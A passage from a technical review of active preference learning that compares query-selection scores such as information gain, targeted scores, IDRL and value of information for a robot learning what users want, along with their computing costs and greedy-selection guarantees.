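The robot finds the best action for each sampled weight vector and groups the samples by that action. Averaging the choice model within each group gives the probability of each answer when the best action is known. For L, each group contains equal numbers of people who prefer lifts and people who prefer ramps. The answer therefore doesn't help the robot predict the best action.

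The score can still be positive for a worthless question. In the earlier example with an angle θ between 0° and 60°, a wide motion is best above 45° and a fast one below. Asking whether θ is above 45° provides 0.81 bits about the best motion, and asking whether it is above 30° provides 0.31 bits. This improves on ordinary information gain, which ranked the 30° question higher, but that question still gets a positive score even though the robot would move fast whatever the answer.

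### Two mugs

Ordinary information gain also does not account for stakes, as the questions about the cup and the milk showed. To test whether targeting helps with that, we can add a similar choice between two mugs to the running example. Half of users prefer each mug, whatever their other tastes, and getting the preferred mug is worth 0.01. Query M asks which mug the user prefers, and the answer is noise-free.

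| Query | Information about all weights (bits) | Information about the best action (bits) | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| S (fast or careful) | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.8 |
| L (lift or ramp) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| M (which mug) | 1 | 1 | 0.005 |

The best action now includes the right mug, so M provides a full bit about it and ranks above S, even though S is worth 160 times as much. Targeting removed the irrelevant question but doesn't account for stakes, because the target records which action is best but not by how much. Filstroff and colleagues' score has this limitation, since it depends only on each treatment's probability of being best.

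One possible remedy is to target regret. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) does this for a robot that learns from demonstrations and chooses where each one starts. The robot compares the action it currently plans in each situation with every alternative. It labels the planned action "correct" if the alternative is no better, "approximately correct" if the alternative is better by less than a set tolerance, and "not correct" otherwise. Because the true labels are uncertain, the robot requests the demonstration expected to give the most information about them.

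With a tolerance of 0.05, these labels do not solve the mug problem. Whichever mug the robot plans to use is equally likely to be "correct" or "approximately correct", so M still provides 1 bit. If the designer merged those two labels, M would provide no information and S would still provide 0.72 bits, but the resulting labels would not distinguish a loss of 6 from a loss of 0.06.

The same target works for comparisons as for demonstrations, because the robot can compute the labels from sampled rewards. The robot only has to replace the probability of a demonstration with the choice model. Bajgar and colleagues' guarantee is harder to transfer. They prove that while the robot still has too high a chance of large regret, at least one starting point offers a minimum amount of information, so the expected number of demonstrations is finite. The proof requires that a person can show what they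 would do in exactly the situation where the robot may be wrong, but a robot with a fixed pool of clips may have no comparison that isolates that choice.

The guarantee is also very loose. For a grid of 100 cells with four actions, a discount factor of 0.9, β = 4 and an allowed 10% chance of regret above 0.1, their formula permits about 1.5 trillion demonstrations. One version of their method met the same goal within 50 demonstrations on a grid that size.

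### Putting the size of the loss into the target

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, by Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, gives two reasons for not targeting the identity of the best policy, meaning the best rule for what to do in every situation. Keeping track of a probability for every possible policy is impractical, and identifying the best one hardly matters if the leading candidates earn similar rewards. Their method, IDRL, targets differences in return, the total reward that a policy earns:

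1. The robot draws several reward functions from its belief and computes the best policy for each.
2. It finds the two policies whose difference in return is most uncertain.
3. It asks the query that provides the most information about that difference.

They illustrate the idea with a robot that can make only four moves to collect food for a person. Both of its plausible routes pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn.

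IDRL accounts for stakes because both of its implementations use normal distributions. The entropy of a normal distribution rises with its variance, so step 2 selects the pair with the largest variance and step 3 selects the query that leaves the least variance. In the mug example, step 2 selects two policies that differ in both speed and mug. Speed contributes 7.84 to the variance of their difference, which S would remove, and the mug contributes 0.0001, which M would remove, so the robot asks S.

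This result depends on using variance rather than entropy. The example has a few separate kinds of user, and the entropy of separate possibilities ignores how far apart they are. With entropy, M would provide 1 bit about the difference in return and S would provide 0.72 bits, so a program that applied the steps literally would ask about the mug.

Choosing queries by variance can also select the less valuable question. Suppose using a tray gains 9 for 90% of users and loses 1 for the rest, while playing a chime gains 1 for half of users and loses 1 for the other half. The variance is 9 for the tray and 1 for the chime, so IDRL asks about the tray. But the robot would use the tray without asking, so the question only avoids a loss of 1 for a tenth of users, which is worth 0.1. Asking about the chime is worth 0.5, because the robot can then play it only for the half of users who gain 1.

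*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, by Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, lets the designer decide what counts as a good enough answer. The designer supplies a function f(w, w′) that measures how well two sets of reward weights agree for the purpose at hand. The robot then asks the query after which two weight vectors drawn from its updated belief should agree most:

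Score(Q) = Σᵣ pᵣ · E[f(w, w′)], with w and w′ drawn from bᵣ

Computed directly, this would require new samples for every answer to every candidate query. Bayes' rule avoids that. The updated probability of w is its current probability times P(r | w)/pᵣ, and the same holds for w′. Multiplying both factors by the pᵣ in front leaves a single pᵣ in the denominator:

Score(Q) = Σᵣ E[P(r | w) · P(r | w′) · f(w, w′)] / pᵣ, with w and w′ drawn from b

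The robot can now score every query with one set of samples from the current belief. If f is 1 when two users want the same speed and 0 otherwise, S scores 1, because everyone who gives the same answer wants the same speed. L scores 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, which is the probability, before the robot asks anything, that two users drawn from the belief want the same speed.

Ellis and colleagues tested three agreement measures:

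- **Log-likelihood** takes a set of comparisons and adds up the log probabilities that a person with one set of weights would give the answers favoured by the other, in both directions.
- **EPIC** is a distance between reward functions that ignores changes that cannot alter the best policy. The measure is the distance with its sign reversed.
- **ρ-projection** turns each reward function into softmax probabilities over a list of motions. The measure is the distance between the two lists of probabilities, again with its sign reversed.

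These measures treat stakes differently. Under the softmax model, the log probability of the better option exceeds that of the worse one by β times their difference in reward, so log-likelihood penalises each disagreement in proportion to what is at stake. With β = 1, the penalty is 1 + 6 = 7 when two users disagree about speed and 0.02 when they disagree about mugs. The ρ-projection distance is at most √2, so very large stakes count for little more than large ones. EPIC ignores the overall scale of a reward function, so the distance stays the same if a user cares ten times as much about everything.

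The table applies several of these scores to the three queries. The units differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Score | S | L | M | Asked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information about all weights | 0.72 | 1 | 1 | L or M |
| Information about the best action | 0.72 | 0 | 1 | M |
| Information about regret, three labels | 0.72 | 0 | 1 | M |
| Information about regret, two labels | 0.72 | 0 | 0 | S |
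| Fall in variance of the return difference | 7.84 | 0 | 0.0001 | S |
| Rise in log-likelihood agreement | 2.24 | 0 | 0.01 | S |
| Value of information | 0.8 | 0 | 0.005 | S |

Wilde and colleagues' regret score would also favour speed over mugs, at least in Ellis and colleagues' version, which uses differences in reward instead of ratios.

A designer could bring Ellis and colleagues' score closer to value of information by letting f(w, w′) be the utility that a user with weights w′ gets from the best action for w. The score would then be the expected utility of a robot that draws one weight vector from its updated belief and acts on it. Such a robot takes more risks than one that maximises expected utility. Without asking, it would move fast 80% of the time and get an average utility of −0.32, whereas always moving carefully would give 0. S therefore appears to be worth 1.12 instead of 0.8.

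Some recent work on experimental design targets the decision instead of information. *Action-BED* (2026) scores a plan for gathering data by the expected loss of the best action afterwards, which amounts to value of information with losses in place of utilities. Go, Qian and Yoon (2026), in *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty*, optimise experiments for a specified decision and prove that parameters irrelevant to it do not affect their design search. In their tests on locating a source, managing an epidemic and controlling drug doses, many more designs were nearly optimal when judged by the decision than when judged by information gain.

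### Does targeting help in practice?

Targeting helps most when much of what the robot could learn is irrelevant to its task. Lindner and colleagues simulated two robots, a "swimmer" and a four-legged "ant", that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. A simulated expert rated clips of movement from all over the corridor. The table shows the regret of the learned policy after 20 ratings.

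| Method | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL, candidate policies computed once | 7.6 | 12 |
| IDRL, candidate policies updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |

Ordinary information gain did no better than random queries because it spread its queries over the whole corridor. IDRL first queried clips near the starting point, then clips farther along as the learned policy began to move down the corridor. It found better policies without necessarily learning a more accurate reward function overall.

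On the Driver task from earlier experiments, IDRL's advantage over information gain was small. Lindner and colleagues also tested it on eight standard movement tasks with 1,400 simulated comparisons each. IDRL learned faster on average, but results varied by task. It was clearly better on a hopping robot, about equal on a walking one, and worse than random questions on a running "half cheetah". IDRL could also ask about extra clips taken from its candidate policies. Performance usually fell when the researchers removed these clips, so they explain part of the difference.

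Bajgar and colleagues' experiments show more directly when the choice of target matters. In one 10-by-10 grid, the robot always started from one of two cells, so it would never visit much of the grid. The experiments compared information gain about the reward with information gain about regret, weighted by how often the robot would visit each cell. The weighted version reached zero regret by the 50th query and did much better than the reward version. Without the weighting, targeting regret was no better than targeting the reward, because the unweighted score also counts information about how to act in cells the robot never visits. In an 8-by-8 grid where the robot could start anywhere, the reward and regret targets performed about equally well.

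Ellis and colleagues tested transfer, in which the robot asks its questions in one setting and uses the reward in another:

- **Synthetic data.** Motions had 15 features. In the new setting, ten of them followed a different distribution, with values close to either −1 or 1.
- **Assistive robot.** A simulated Sawyer arm learned where to hold a spoon to feed a patient, and the researchers evaluated the reward on a different arm, a Jaco. There were 20 possible spoon positions.
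- **Reddit comments.** The program compared comments from a forum for veterinary questions and had to judge comments from a philosophy forum. It described each comment by features such as sentiment, readability and relevance to the original post.

All the agreement-based scores the researchers tested outperformed ordinary information gain in all three settings, by up to 85%. On the synthetic data, each score did best on its own measure. On Reddit, however, the log-likelihood score eventually beat the ρ-projection score even on the ρ-projection measure. They suggest that greedy selection may be responsible.

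These results favour targeting for two reasons besides the score itself. The researchers judged success by the same agreement measures that the new scores maximise, not by how well a robot behaved. The new scores can also use examples from the new setting, which ordinary information gain ignores. The Reddit test is weak evidence about real readers, because simulated users answered the questions and the "views on writing quality" were 50 random sets of weights.

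In *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes*, Giordani, Even and colleagues (2026) describe a medical experiment that separates knowledge of the new setting from the choice of target. The experiment involves two drugs for Parkinson's disease that affect 13 symptoms and side effects differently. Clinicians compare pairs of outcomes, and the program learns how to trade one symptom off against another. For each kind of patient, the target is the probability that a clinician would prefer the outcome under the first drug to the outcome under the second. The program recommends the first drug if this probability is above one half.

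The researchers approximate the target by a weighted average of differences in utility, with the most weight on the pairs of outcomes that are hardest for the program to rank. This makes the target and the utility difference in any query jointly normal, so the program can calculate the score without refitting its model. If the two are uncorrelated, the query scores zero even when the program cannot predict the clinician's answer at all, as with L.

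They compared this score with ordinary information gain and with a score that targets the answers to individual comparisons for the same patients. The table shows 1,000 times the squared error in the estimated probabilities after 80 simulated answers. "Mild" and "strong" refer to how much the two drugs' effects differ.

| Method | Almost no difference | Mild | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 2.9 | 10.6 | 24.3 |
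| Information about the whole utility function | 1.3 | 8.7 | 18.3 |
| Information about individual comparisons | 1.1 | 5.3 | 6.6 |
| Information about the treatment effect | 1.3 | 2.4 | 1.3 |

Knowing which patients matter explains part of the improvement. Targeting the treatment effect adds to it when the drugs differ, though mainly early on. After 150 answers in the strong case, the error was 0.4 when targeting the treatment effect and 0.6 when targeting the individual comparisons. Targeting the treatment effect also led to better recommendations in the mild case, with about a third of the regret of the individual-comparison score after 80 answers.

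Giordani and colleagues' score does not take stakes into account, although their measure of regret does. If a patient's probability is known to be between 0.8 and 0.9, a more precise estimate cannot change the recommendation, but it still adds bits to the score.

Choosing a narrower target does not correct a mistaken belief. Merker and colleagues tested a robot that sought information only about the features a person had neglected in their demonstrations, but kept the misleading belief those demonstrations had produced. This robot learned more slowly than one that corrected the belief and then used ordinary information gain. Averaged over 20 simulated configurations, correcting the belief before using ordinary information gain raised the robot's reward by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with using ordinary information gain with the uncorrected belief.

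### The case for a broad target

A narrow target requires the designer to know what the robot will have to decide. Even L has some value if the robot might move to a building with both a lift and a ramp. If the preferred route is worth 1 more than the other and the chance of a move is 10%, L is worth 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. That is ten times the value of M but far below the value of S, which is 0.8.

One solution is for the score to cover all the tasks the robot may face, weighted by their probability, as for the robot that makes many journeys. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that IDRL may not be the best way to learn a reward that generalises, and propose extending it to a range of environments. As the range grows, more of the weights become relevant. If it includes every choice that the weights could affect, a complete list of best actions determines the weights except for their overall scale,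 and the targeted score comes close to ordinary information gain. The similar results in Bajgar and colleagues' second grid fit this pattern, since a robot that can start anywhere needs to know about most of the grid.

How broadly the robot should ask depends on whether it can ask again. If the same user will be available after the move, L can wait until then. If the robot learns a reward once, in simulation, and then uses it for years, any weight the questions didn't cover stays unknown. Tung and colleagues make the related point that questions from a single environment may not show enough variation in the features, so the learned reward may fail in other environments.

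A narrow focus can also do harm within a single task. In some of Merker and colleagues' simulations, the robot told users to attend only to a neglected feature. When only one feature was neglected, the learned reward improved at first and then got worse, because the answers made the robot increasingly sure that the feature mattered but gave no information about how to balance it against the others. Giordani and colleagues warn of a similar risk in a program that concentrates on a target population of patients, which may learn the preferences relevant to rare groups in that population less accurately.

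Sometimes the robot does not make the final decision. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) considers the case where someone else will use the data, following a rule the experimenter may not know. Suppose a safety officer will make the robot move carefully whatever users say. S is then worth nothing, though it would be worth 0.8 to a robot free to act on the answer. The paper scores each experiment by the experimenter's expected loss under the other person's rule, averaged over the rules that person might use.

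Some studies have no decision to target. Bajgar and colleagues recommend information gain about the reward when researchers want to learn the reward itself, for example what motivates mice in a maze or what drivers care about. *Active Inference with People* (2026) likewise reserves pure information gain for Lindley's original purpose, which was to gain knowledge rather than to reach a decision.

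## What does each score cost to compute?

Value of information ranks the queries in the running example correctly and doesn't require anyone to pick a target. Most systems still use a proxy score, largely because value of information takes more calculation.

### Counting the work

Suppose a robot has N candidate queries with K possible answers each, and M weight vectors sampled from its belief. Volume removal and information gain both require the probability of every answer to every query under every sampled weight vector, which takes N × K × M evaluations of the choice model. The sums and logarithms that follow increase the computation by only a small constant factor.

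For value of information, the robot must also choose among its A actions after each answer. It weights the samples by how well they explain the answer, then averages each action's utility over them, for a total of about N × K × M × A operations. If the robot cannot list all its actions, a motion planner has to search for the best one, which takes a separate run for every answer to every query, or N × K runs.

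When reward is a weighted sum of features, an action's expected reward depends only on the average weights, so the robot can average the M samples once per answer and use the result to rate all A actions. This takes M + A steps per answer instead of M × A.

Suppose the robot uses 100 samples and can ask about any two of its 1,000 motions, which gives about 500,000 pairs. The times below assume a billion operations per second and one second per planning run.

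| Score | Work for one question | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Volume removal or information gain | 500,000 × 2 × 100 = 100 million operations | 0.1 seconds |
| Value of information, weighted sum of features | 500,000 × 2 × (100 + 1,000) = 1.1 billion operations | 1.1 seconds |
| Value of information, any utility function | 500,000 × 2 × 100 × 1,000 = 100 billion operations | 100 seconds |
| Value of information, with a planner | 500,000 × 2 = 1 million planning runs | 11.6 days |

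With a list of actions and a simple reward, value of information takes only about 11 times as much computation as information gain. The main obstacle to computing it is running the planner.

One way to avoid this is to plan in advance, as Wilde and colleagues did for their regret score. Planning once for each of 200 sampled weight vectors gives a robot 200 paths and nearly 20,000 pairs to ask about, and the same paths can serve as its list of actions. However, the list may leave out compromise paths, which can be best on average across the weight vectors even if they aren't best for any one of them.

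### When the best recommendations are also the best question

When a shop shows a customer two products, it is recommending both and also asking a question, because the customer's choice reveals something about their preferences. *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2010) showed that under general assumptions the best set to recommend is also the query with the highest value of information. The full proofs are in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020).

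A set's value as a recommendation is the expected utility of the option the user picks from it. Its value as a query is the expected utility of the system's best action after hearing the choice. With noise-free answers, the proof has three steps:

1. A set is worth at least as much as a query as it is as a recommendation, because the system can always give the user the option they just picked.
2. Take any query and replace each option with the action the system would choose if the user picked that option. As a recommendation, the new set is worth at least as much as the old one was as a query, because users can now choose the best of those actions for themselves.
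3. The best recommendation set is worth at least as much as the new set from step 2. By step 1, it is worth at least that much as a query too, so no query of the same size can beat it.

The replacement in step 2 uses only actions the system can take, so when answers are noise-free, a robot in a building without lifts never needs to ask about them. In the running example, the only two different actions available are fast and careful movement, and query S compares them.

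One of Viappiani and Boutilier's examples has four laptops. One scores 1 for speed and 0.05 for battery life, and another has those scores reversed. The other two are compromises, one scoring 0.6 for speed and 0.5 for battery life and the other the reverse. Half of users care only about speed and half only about battery life. A compromise is the best single recommendation, with an average utility of 0.55 against 0.525 for either extreme. But if users can choose from two laptops, showing both extremes gives everyone a utility of 1, while showing both compromises gives them only 0.6.

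If answers were noise-free, the two compromises would still be a perfect question, because the user's choice would reveal which extreme to recommend. Under the softmax model with β = 10, however, users pick the compromise they prefer only 73% of the time, so the expected utility after that question is about 0.74, compared with almost 1 after a question about the extremes.

Softmax noise also weakens the theorem. When two options differ in utility by z, the user picks the worse one with probability 1/(1 + exp(βz)) and then loses z. Mistakes are rare when z is large and lose little utility when z is small, so the expected loss never exceeds about 0.28/β. Viappiani and Boutilier prove that for two-way comparisons the best recommendation set falls short of the best query by at most this amount.

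This guarantee is weak when people answer very unreliably. In another of their examples, with five items and β = 1, the best recommendation pair has a value of information of 0.005, while the best query has 0.020. The shortfall of 0.015 is well within the limit of 0.28, but the recommendation pair provides only a quarter of the available value. The best query includes the item that is worst on average, but its two items have very different features, which makes the answers more reliable.

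### Finding the best set quickly

In the case with 1,000 motions, checking every pair as a recommendation takes about 100 million operations, the same as information gain. Viappiani and Boutilier describe two faster methods:

- **Greedy construction** starts with the best single action and adds whichever option raises the value of the set most. This takes about 400,000 operations.
- **Query iteration** starts with any set and repeats the replacement from step 2 until nothing changes. Each round takes about 200,000 operations.

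With noise-free answers, greedy construction achieves at least 75% of the highest possible expected utility for a pair. This guarantee is limited because it covers total utility, not the improvement from asking. In the five-item example, expected utility is 0.55 without a query and 0.674 after the best noise-free query, so asking nothing already achieves 82% of the maximum.

Query iteration can get stuck. If it starts from L, it replaces both clips with careful movement, the robot's best action after either answer, and ends with a trivial query. Viappiani and Boutilier avoid this by starting with a query that pairs the best action for the current belief with the best action for a randomly sampled user who would prefer something else. In the running example, that gives S immediately.

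The tests of these methods used simulated users and lists of 81 to 506 items. For pairs from the longest list, an exhaustive search for the best set took 41 seconds, greedy construction 0.06 seconds and query iteration 0.01 seconds. In a noise-free test on 187 rental flats, greedy construction did almost as well as the exhaustive search and found the user's best flat after roughly 10 to 15 questions. Drawing new samples took much longer than either of the faster methods. The system used 50,000 samples and had to replace them every four to eight questions, which took 30 to 60 seconds. Every score that uses samples needs time for this step. The tests compared the Bayesian methods with random queries and with the items with the highest expected utility, but not with information gain.

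### Searching a million items with gradients

Even query iteration has to rate every available item in each round. Vendrov and colleagues avoid this by letting the options take any feature values, even if no real item matches them. Their program adjusts those values in whichever direction raises the value of information most, then converts the results into real items. Choosing the nearest real items could produce a pair that differs only in some unimportant way, so the program instead uses the replacement step, taking the best real item after each possible answer.

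The method assumes that utility is a weighted sum of features. For films and books, these features are numbers learned from ratings. The method also needs a good starting point, because the search can stop at a local peak. The table shows the average time in seconds to choose one question. Following Viappiani and Boutilier's result, ContFree uses the same points as options and as later recommendations. ContAlter periodically searches for real recommendations instead.

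| Items and options per query | Greedy construction | ContAlter | ContFree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,682 films, 2 options | 0.01 | 2.56 | 0.88 |
| 1 million books, 2 options | 4.26 | 2.96 | 0.94 |
| 1 million books, 5 options | 17.62 | 3.14 | 1.00 |

Gradient methods save time only when the catalogue is very large, and they can find worse questions. On the book data, the first question they found was worth about 0.076, compared with 0.089 for the other methods.

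With 5,000 artificial items, ContAlter needed five questions to cut regret from 10.45 to 1, while greedy construction and query iteration needed seven. On the film data, all three needed six questions to cut regret by about 90%. A much simpler method, which showed the favourite films of two randomly sampled users, needed only five. Choosing sensible candidates can evidently provide much of the benefit of a score that is slow to compute. All the users were simulated, and information gain was again not among the baselines.

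### Looking up the value of each action

A robot that asks questions while working has no time to run a planner. Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, do the planning during training instead. They train a neural network to estimate the total future reward of each action in each situation, under many possible preferences. While working, the robot averages these estimates over its belief about what the person wants and picks the action with the highest average. It can do the same with the belief it would hold after each possible answer, so finding the best action takes only a few sums.

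The simulated car has five actions, including changing lanes and slowing down, so only ten comparisons are possible. With 100 sampled preferences, the full calculation takes 10 × 2 × 100 × 5 = 10,000 operations. The car asks the most valuable question if that question's value exceeds a threshold the designer sets.

The method assumes that training covered preferences like the person's and that the person can answer immediately. Its averaged estimates are too optimistic because they assume that the robot will know exactly what the person wants after its next action. The method also assumes that the robot will ask no more questions, which makes its estimate of a question's value too pessimistic. Myers and colleagues suggest that these errors may partly cancel out.

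The paper's printed formula contains a slip that would give every question a value of zero. It picks the best action separately for each possible preference and then averages, as if the robot already knew what the person wanted. For S, this gives 0.8 both before and after the answer. The robot has to average over the possible preferences first and then pick one action, as it does in the policy the paper describes.

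In a study with 22 people, the car using value of information asked 8.2 questions on average. A car that asked whenever it was uncertain about the value of its best action asked 10.3, and one that asked at random asked 8.8. On a 7-point scale, people's agreement that the car asked at important decision points was 5.3 for value of information, significantly higher than 4.0 for the uncertainty method and 4.2 for random asking. Four other ratings also favoured value of information, but not significantly over the uncertainty method. Among people who cared most about speed, the car's average speed differed from their preference by 7.9% with value of information, 14.7% with the uncertainty method and 11.3% with random asking. The uncertainty method uses the spread of a single value to decide when to ask, so this study does not test information gain either.

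### Why information gain remains common

Computing information gain requires only a choice model and samples from the belief, so a designer can use it before deciding how the robot will plan or what it will do. Recent work has reduced the computation needed to draw those samples and has improved the candidate queries.

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, extend the score to rewards represented by neural networks. Even their small standard network has more than 4,000 parameters, and a normal distribution over 4,000 parameters needs a table of 16 million variances and covariances. Their method, PreferenceEKF, works in four steps:

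1. It trains the network on a small initial set of comparisons and records how the parameters change.
2. It finds the 200 directions that best describe those changes and represents the belief as a normal distribution along them. The table now has only 40,000 entries.
3. After each answer, it updates this distribution with an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. It doesn't need to process earlier answers again.
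4. It samples 100 networks from the distribution and uses them to calculate the information gain of each candidate query.

On 12 simulated control tasks with 60 queries each, PreferenceEKF predicted new comparisons at least as well as four other ways of representing uncertainty. It ran about five times as fast as training five separate networks. Besides information gain, Zhou and Biyik tried two other scores, disagreement between the networks and the entropy of the predicted answer. Information gain was the only score with which all five methods did at least as well as with random queries.

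They did not test value of information. They trained each control policy for a million steps, so scoring just 1,000 candidate queries directly would have required 2,000 such training runs per question. Some of the methods they tested predicted comparisons better than others, but the learned rewards produced policies that performed about equally well, which is a reason to consider how queries affect decisions.

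Tung and colleagues keep information gain as the score in CRED but use computation to find better candidates. The candidates are the best motions for several plausible weight vectors, in environments that distinguish those motions. To limit the computation, CRED plans only for a few sampled weight vectors that point in very different directions. It computes the information gain of every pair of the resulting motions, and repeats this for each environment it tries.

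In simulations with ten users, the final correlation between learned and true rewards was 0.998 for landing a spacecraft, 0.979 for carrying a cup across a table and 0.906 for a delivery route. CRED learned more accurately than information gain applied to random motions, and removing either the contrasting weights or the search over surroundings made learning slower or less accurate. On the delivery task, however, random motions in random surroundings were competitive. The researchers did not use value of information as a baseline here either, and they measured how accurate the rewards were, not how well the robot behaved.

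CRED's candidates resemble the best recommendation sets because each motion is the best one for some plausible user. But the search over surroundings can reintroduce queries that are irrelevant to the decision. In the running example, it could generate a building with a lift and a ramp and then choose L.

Tung and colleagues name computation as a limitation. If CRED tries 20 settings and plans five motions in each, it makes 100 planning runs and produces 200 pairs. Calculating the value of information for those pairs would take another 400 runs, one for each of the two possible answers to each pair. The total would be 500 runs, five times as many as CRED makes but far fewer than the million in the earlier example.

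### When the extra calculation is worthwhile

A score that takes longer to compute is worth using if the better query saves enough human effort, or prevents serious enough mistakes, to justify the extra computing time.

In the running example, a robot that uses information gain asks L before S, so using value of information instead saves one question. If each question takes the person 20 seconds, that saving justifies an extra second of calculation but not an extra 100 seconds. If the person will answer only one question, the robot gains 0.8 by asking S and nothing by asking L. A wait of 100 seconds may then be acceptable, especially if the robot will use the answer for years. The extra calculation gains nothing if both scores would select the same query.

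A robot can also shorten the wait between questions by computing its next question while the person considers the current one. It has to do this for each possible answer, which doubles the work for a two-way comparison.

### Discarding queries before computing their value

A two-stage rule can find the query with the highest value of information without computing the value of every candidate. It relies on the earlier result that a query's value cannot exceed R · √(IG / 2), where R is the range of utilities and IG is the information gain in nats. The rule works as follows:

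1. Compute the information gain of every query and convert it into a ceiling on the query's value.
2. Compute the actual value of one promising query, such as the result of query iteration.
3. Discard every query whose ceiling is below that value.
4. Compute the values of the remaining queries, starting with the highest ceiling. Keep the best value found so far, and stop when the next ceiling is below it.

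The rule is sound because a discarded query is worth no more than its ceiling, and the robot has already found a query worth more than that. The ceiling holds for any belief, including one made up of 100 sampled weight vectors. So if the robot uses the same samples in both stages, it finds the same highest value as it would by computing every query's value from those samples.

In the running example, R is 7 and S is worth 0.8. Once the robot knows this, it can discard any query that provides less than about 0.04 bits. That eliminates T and the hard query from earlier, which provides only 0.007 bits. L passes the first stage, but the second stage shows its value is 0.

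If 90% of the 500,000 pairs fall below the threshold, the slowest calculation with listed actions takes about 10 seconds instead of 100. With a planner, the remaining 50,000 pairs would still need 100,000 runs, or about 28 hours, so the robot would also need a shorter list of candidates.

In *Active Collaborative Filtering*, Boutilier, Zemel and Marlin used a similar idea for recommender systems, with bounds on value of information that greatly reduced the calculation needed while the user waited. Keeping only the 100 most informative queries would not be sound, because a query that yields fewer bits can have much higher stakes, as the milk question did.

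The rule saves the least computation when all the remaining queries have low value. If the best query has a value of only 0.01 and R is still 7, the robot can discard only queries that provide less than about six millionths of a bit of information.

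## How far can greedy selection fall short under each score?

Greedy selection scores one query at a time, so it can miss a query that is useful only together with a later one. The size of the resulting loss depends on the score. For volume removal, researchers have proved a limit on the loss, but only as measured by volume. For information gain about all the weights, guarantees hold under narrower conditions. With value of information or targeted information gain, greedy selection can need dozens of times as many questions as the best plan.

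### Diminishing returns

Most of the proofs rely on submodularity, the formal name for diminishing returns. Let f(A) measure what the robot gains from a set of queries A. The function f is submodular if adding a query q to a small set raises f by at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one:

f(A ∪ {q}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {q}) − f(B), where A is part of B and q is not in B

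Nemhauser and colleagues proved in 1978 that if extra items also never lower f, and f is zero for the empty set, choosing k items greedily achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest value that any k items can reach.

That result covers a list chosen in advance, but a robot that sees each answer before choosing the next query follows a branching plan. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, extended the definition to such plans. Let Δ(q | ψ) be the expected rise in f from query q when the robot already has the answers ψ. The function f is adaptive submodular if

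Δ(q | ψ) ≥ Δ(q | ψ′)

whenever ψ′ contains all the answers in ψ and possibly more. This must hold for every possible set of further answers, not just on average.

If f meets this condition and no query lowers it in expectation, greedy selection with ℓ queries achieves at least 1 − exp(−ℓ/k) of what the best branching plan achieves with k queries. The bound is again 63% when both use the same number of queries. It rises to 95% when greedy selection uses three times as many, the guarantee Sadigh and colleagues gave for volume removal in 2017.

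### What the guarantee means for volume removal

Volume removal meets the condition if the robot measures volume against its starting belief. Take a query with two possible answers, and let a and b be the parts of the starting belief that would remain after each of them. The expected volume removed is

2ab / (a + b)

This never increases when a or b shrinks, and further answers can only shrink them. Dividing it by a + b gives the usual score, 2p(1 − p). Since a + b is the same for every query at a given moment, both versions rank the queries identically.

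Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of user, and one kind would answer a certain query differently from the other nine. If the query is asked first, it removes 0.18 of the starting belief on average. If earlier answers have already eliminated all but that kind and one other, it removes only 0.10 of the starting belief.

Diminishing returns also save computing time. A query's current score can't exceed its old score, computed from the starting belief, so the robot can skip any query whose old score is below the best score it has recomputed. Golovin and Krause tested this shortcut on two sensor-selection problems, where it made greedy selection roughly 4 to 40 times as fast.

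They also limit how many questions greedy selection needs to identify the right candidate when answers are noise-free. On average, it needs at most (ln(1/p_min) + 1)² times as many as the best plan, where p_min is the probability of the least likely candidate. The original theorem had no square, but Nan and Saligrama (2017), in *Comments on the proof of adaptive submodular function minimization*, found an error in its proof, which sorted the candidates into groups and assumed the groups never overlapped. In their counterexample, with five candidates and three yes-or-no tests, two candidates belong to two groups at once. Golovin and Krause added the square and left open whether it is necessary.

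For a million equally likely candidates, the factor is about 15 without the square and 220 with it. Older proofs by Kosaraju and colleagues and by Dasgupta establish a logarithmic bound for this problem in other ways, so the smaller order of growth holds here. Improving on a logarithmic factor is NP-hard, so greedy selection is close to the best that an efficient algorithm can guarantee.

With noisy answers, the guarantee about volume still holds but may mean nothing, as the trivial query T showed.

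### Why papers disagree about information gain

Bıyık and colleagues (2019) use diminishing returns in information gain to justify a rule for when to stop asking, but Ellis and colleagues write that no guarantee is known for choosing queries greedily by information gain. The conflict comes from the difference between a fixed list of queries and a plan that branches on the answers.

For a fixed list, information gain does have diminishing returns, provided that the answers are independent of each other once the weights are known. The standard choice model assumes this. Once the robot has the answer r₁ to one query, the average information from a second query is

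H(r₂ | r₁) − H(r₂ | w)

Without r₁, the first term would be H(r₂), which is at least as large, and the second term would not change. So, on average, knowing the answer to one query never makes another query more informative.

However, it can do so in the following case. A user belongs to group A or group B and has a yes-or-no taste, with all four combinations equally likely. Query 1 reveals the group. Query 2A reveals the taste of a user in group A, while a user in group B answers it at random. Query 2B does the reverse.

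| Query | Bits at first | Bits if the group is A | Bits if the group is B | Average once the group is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2A | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2B | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

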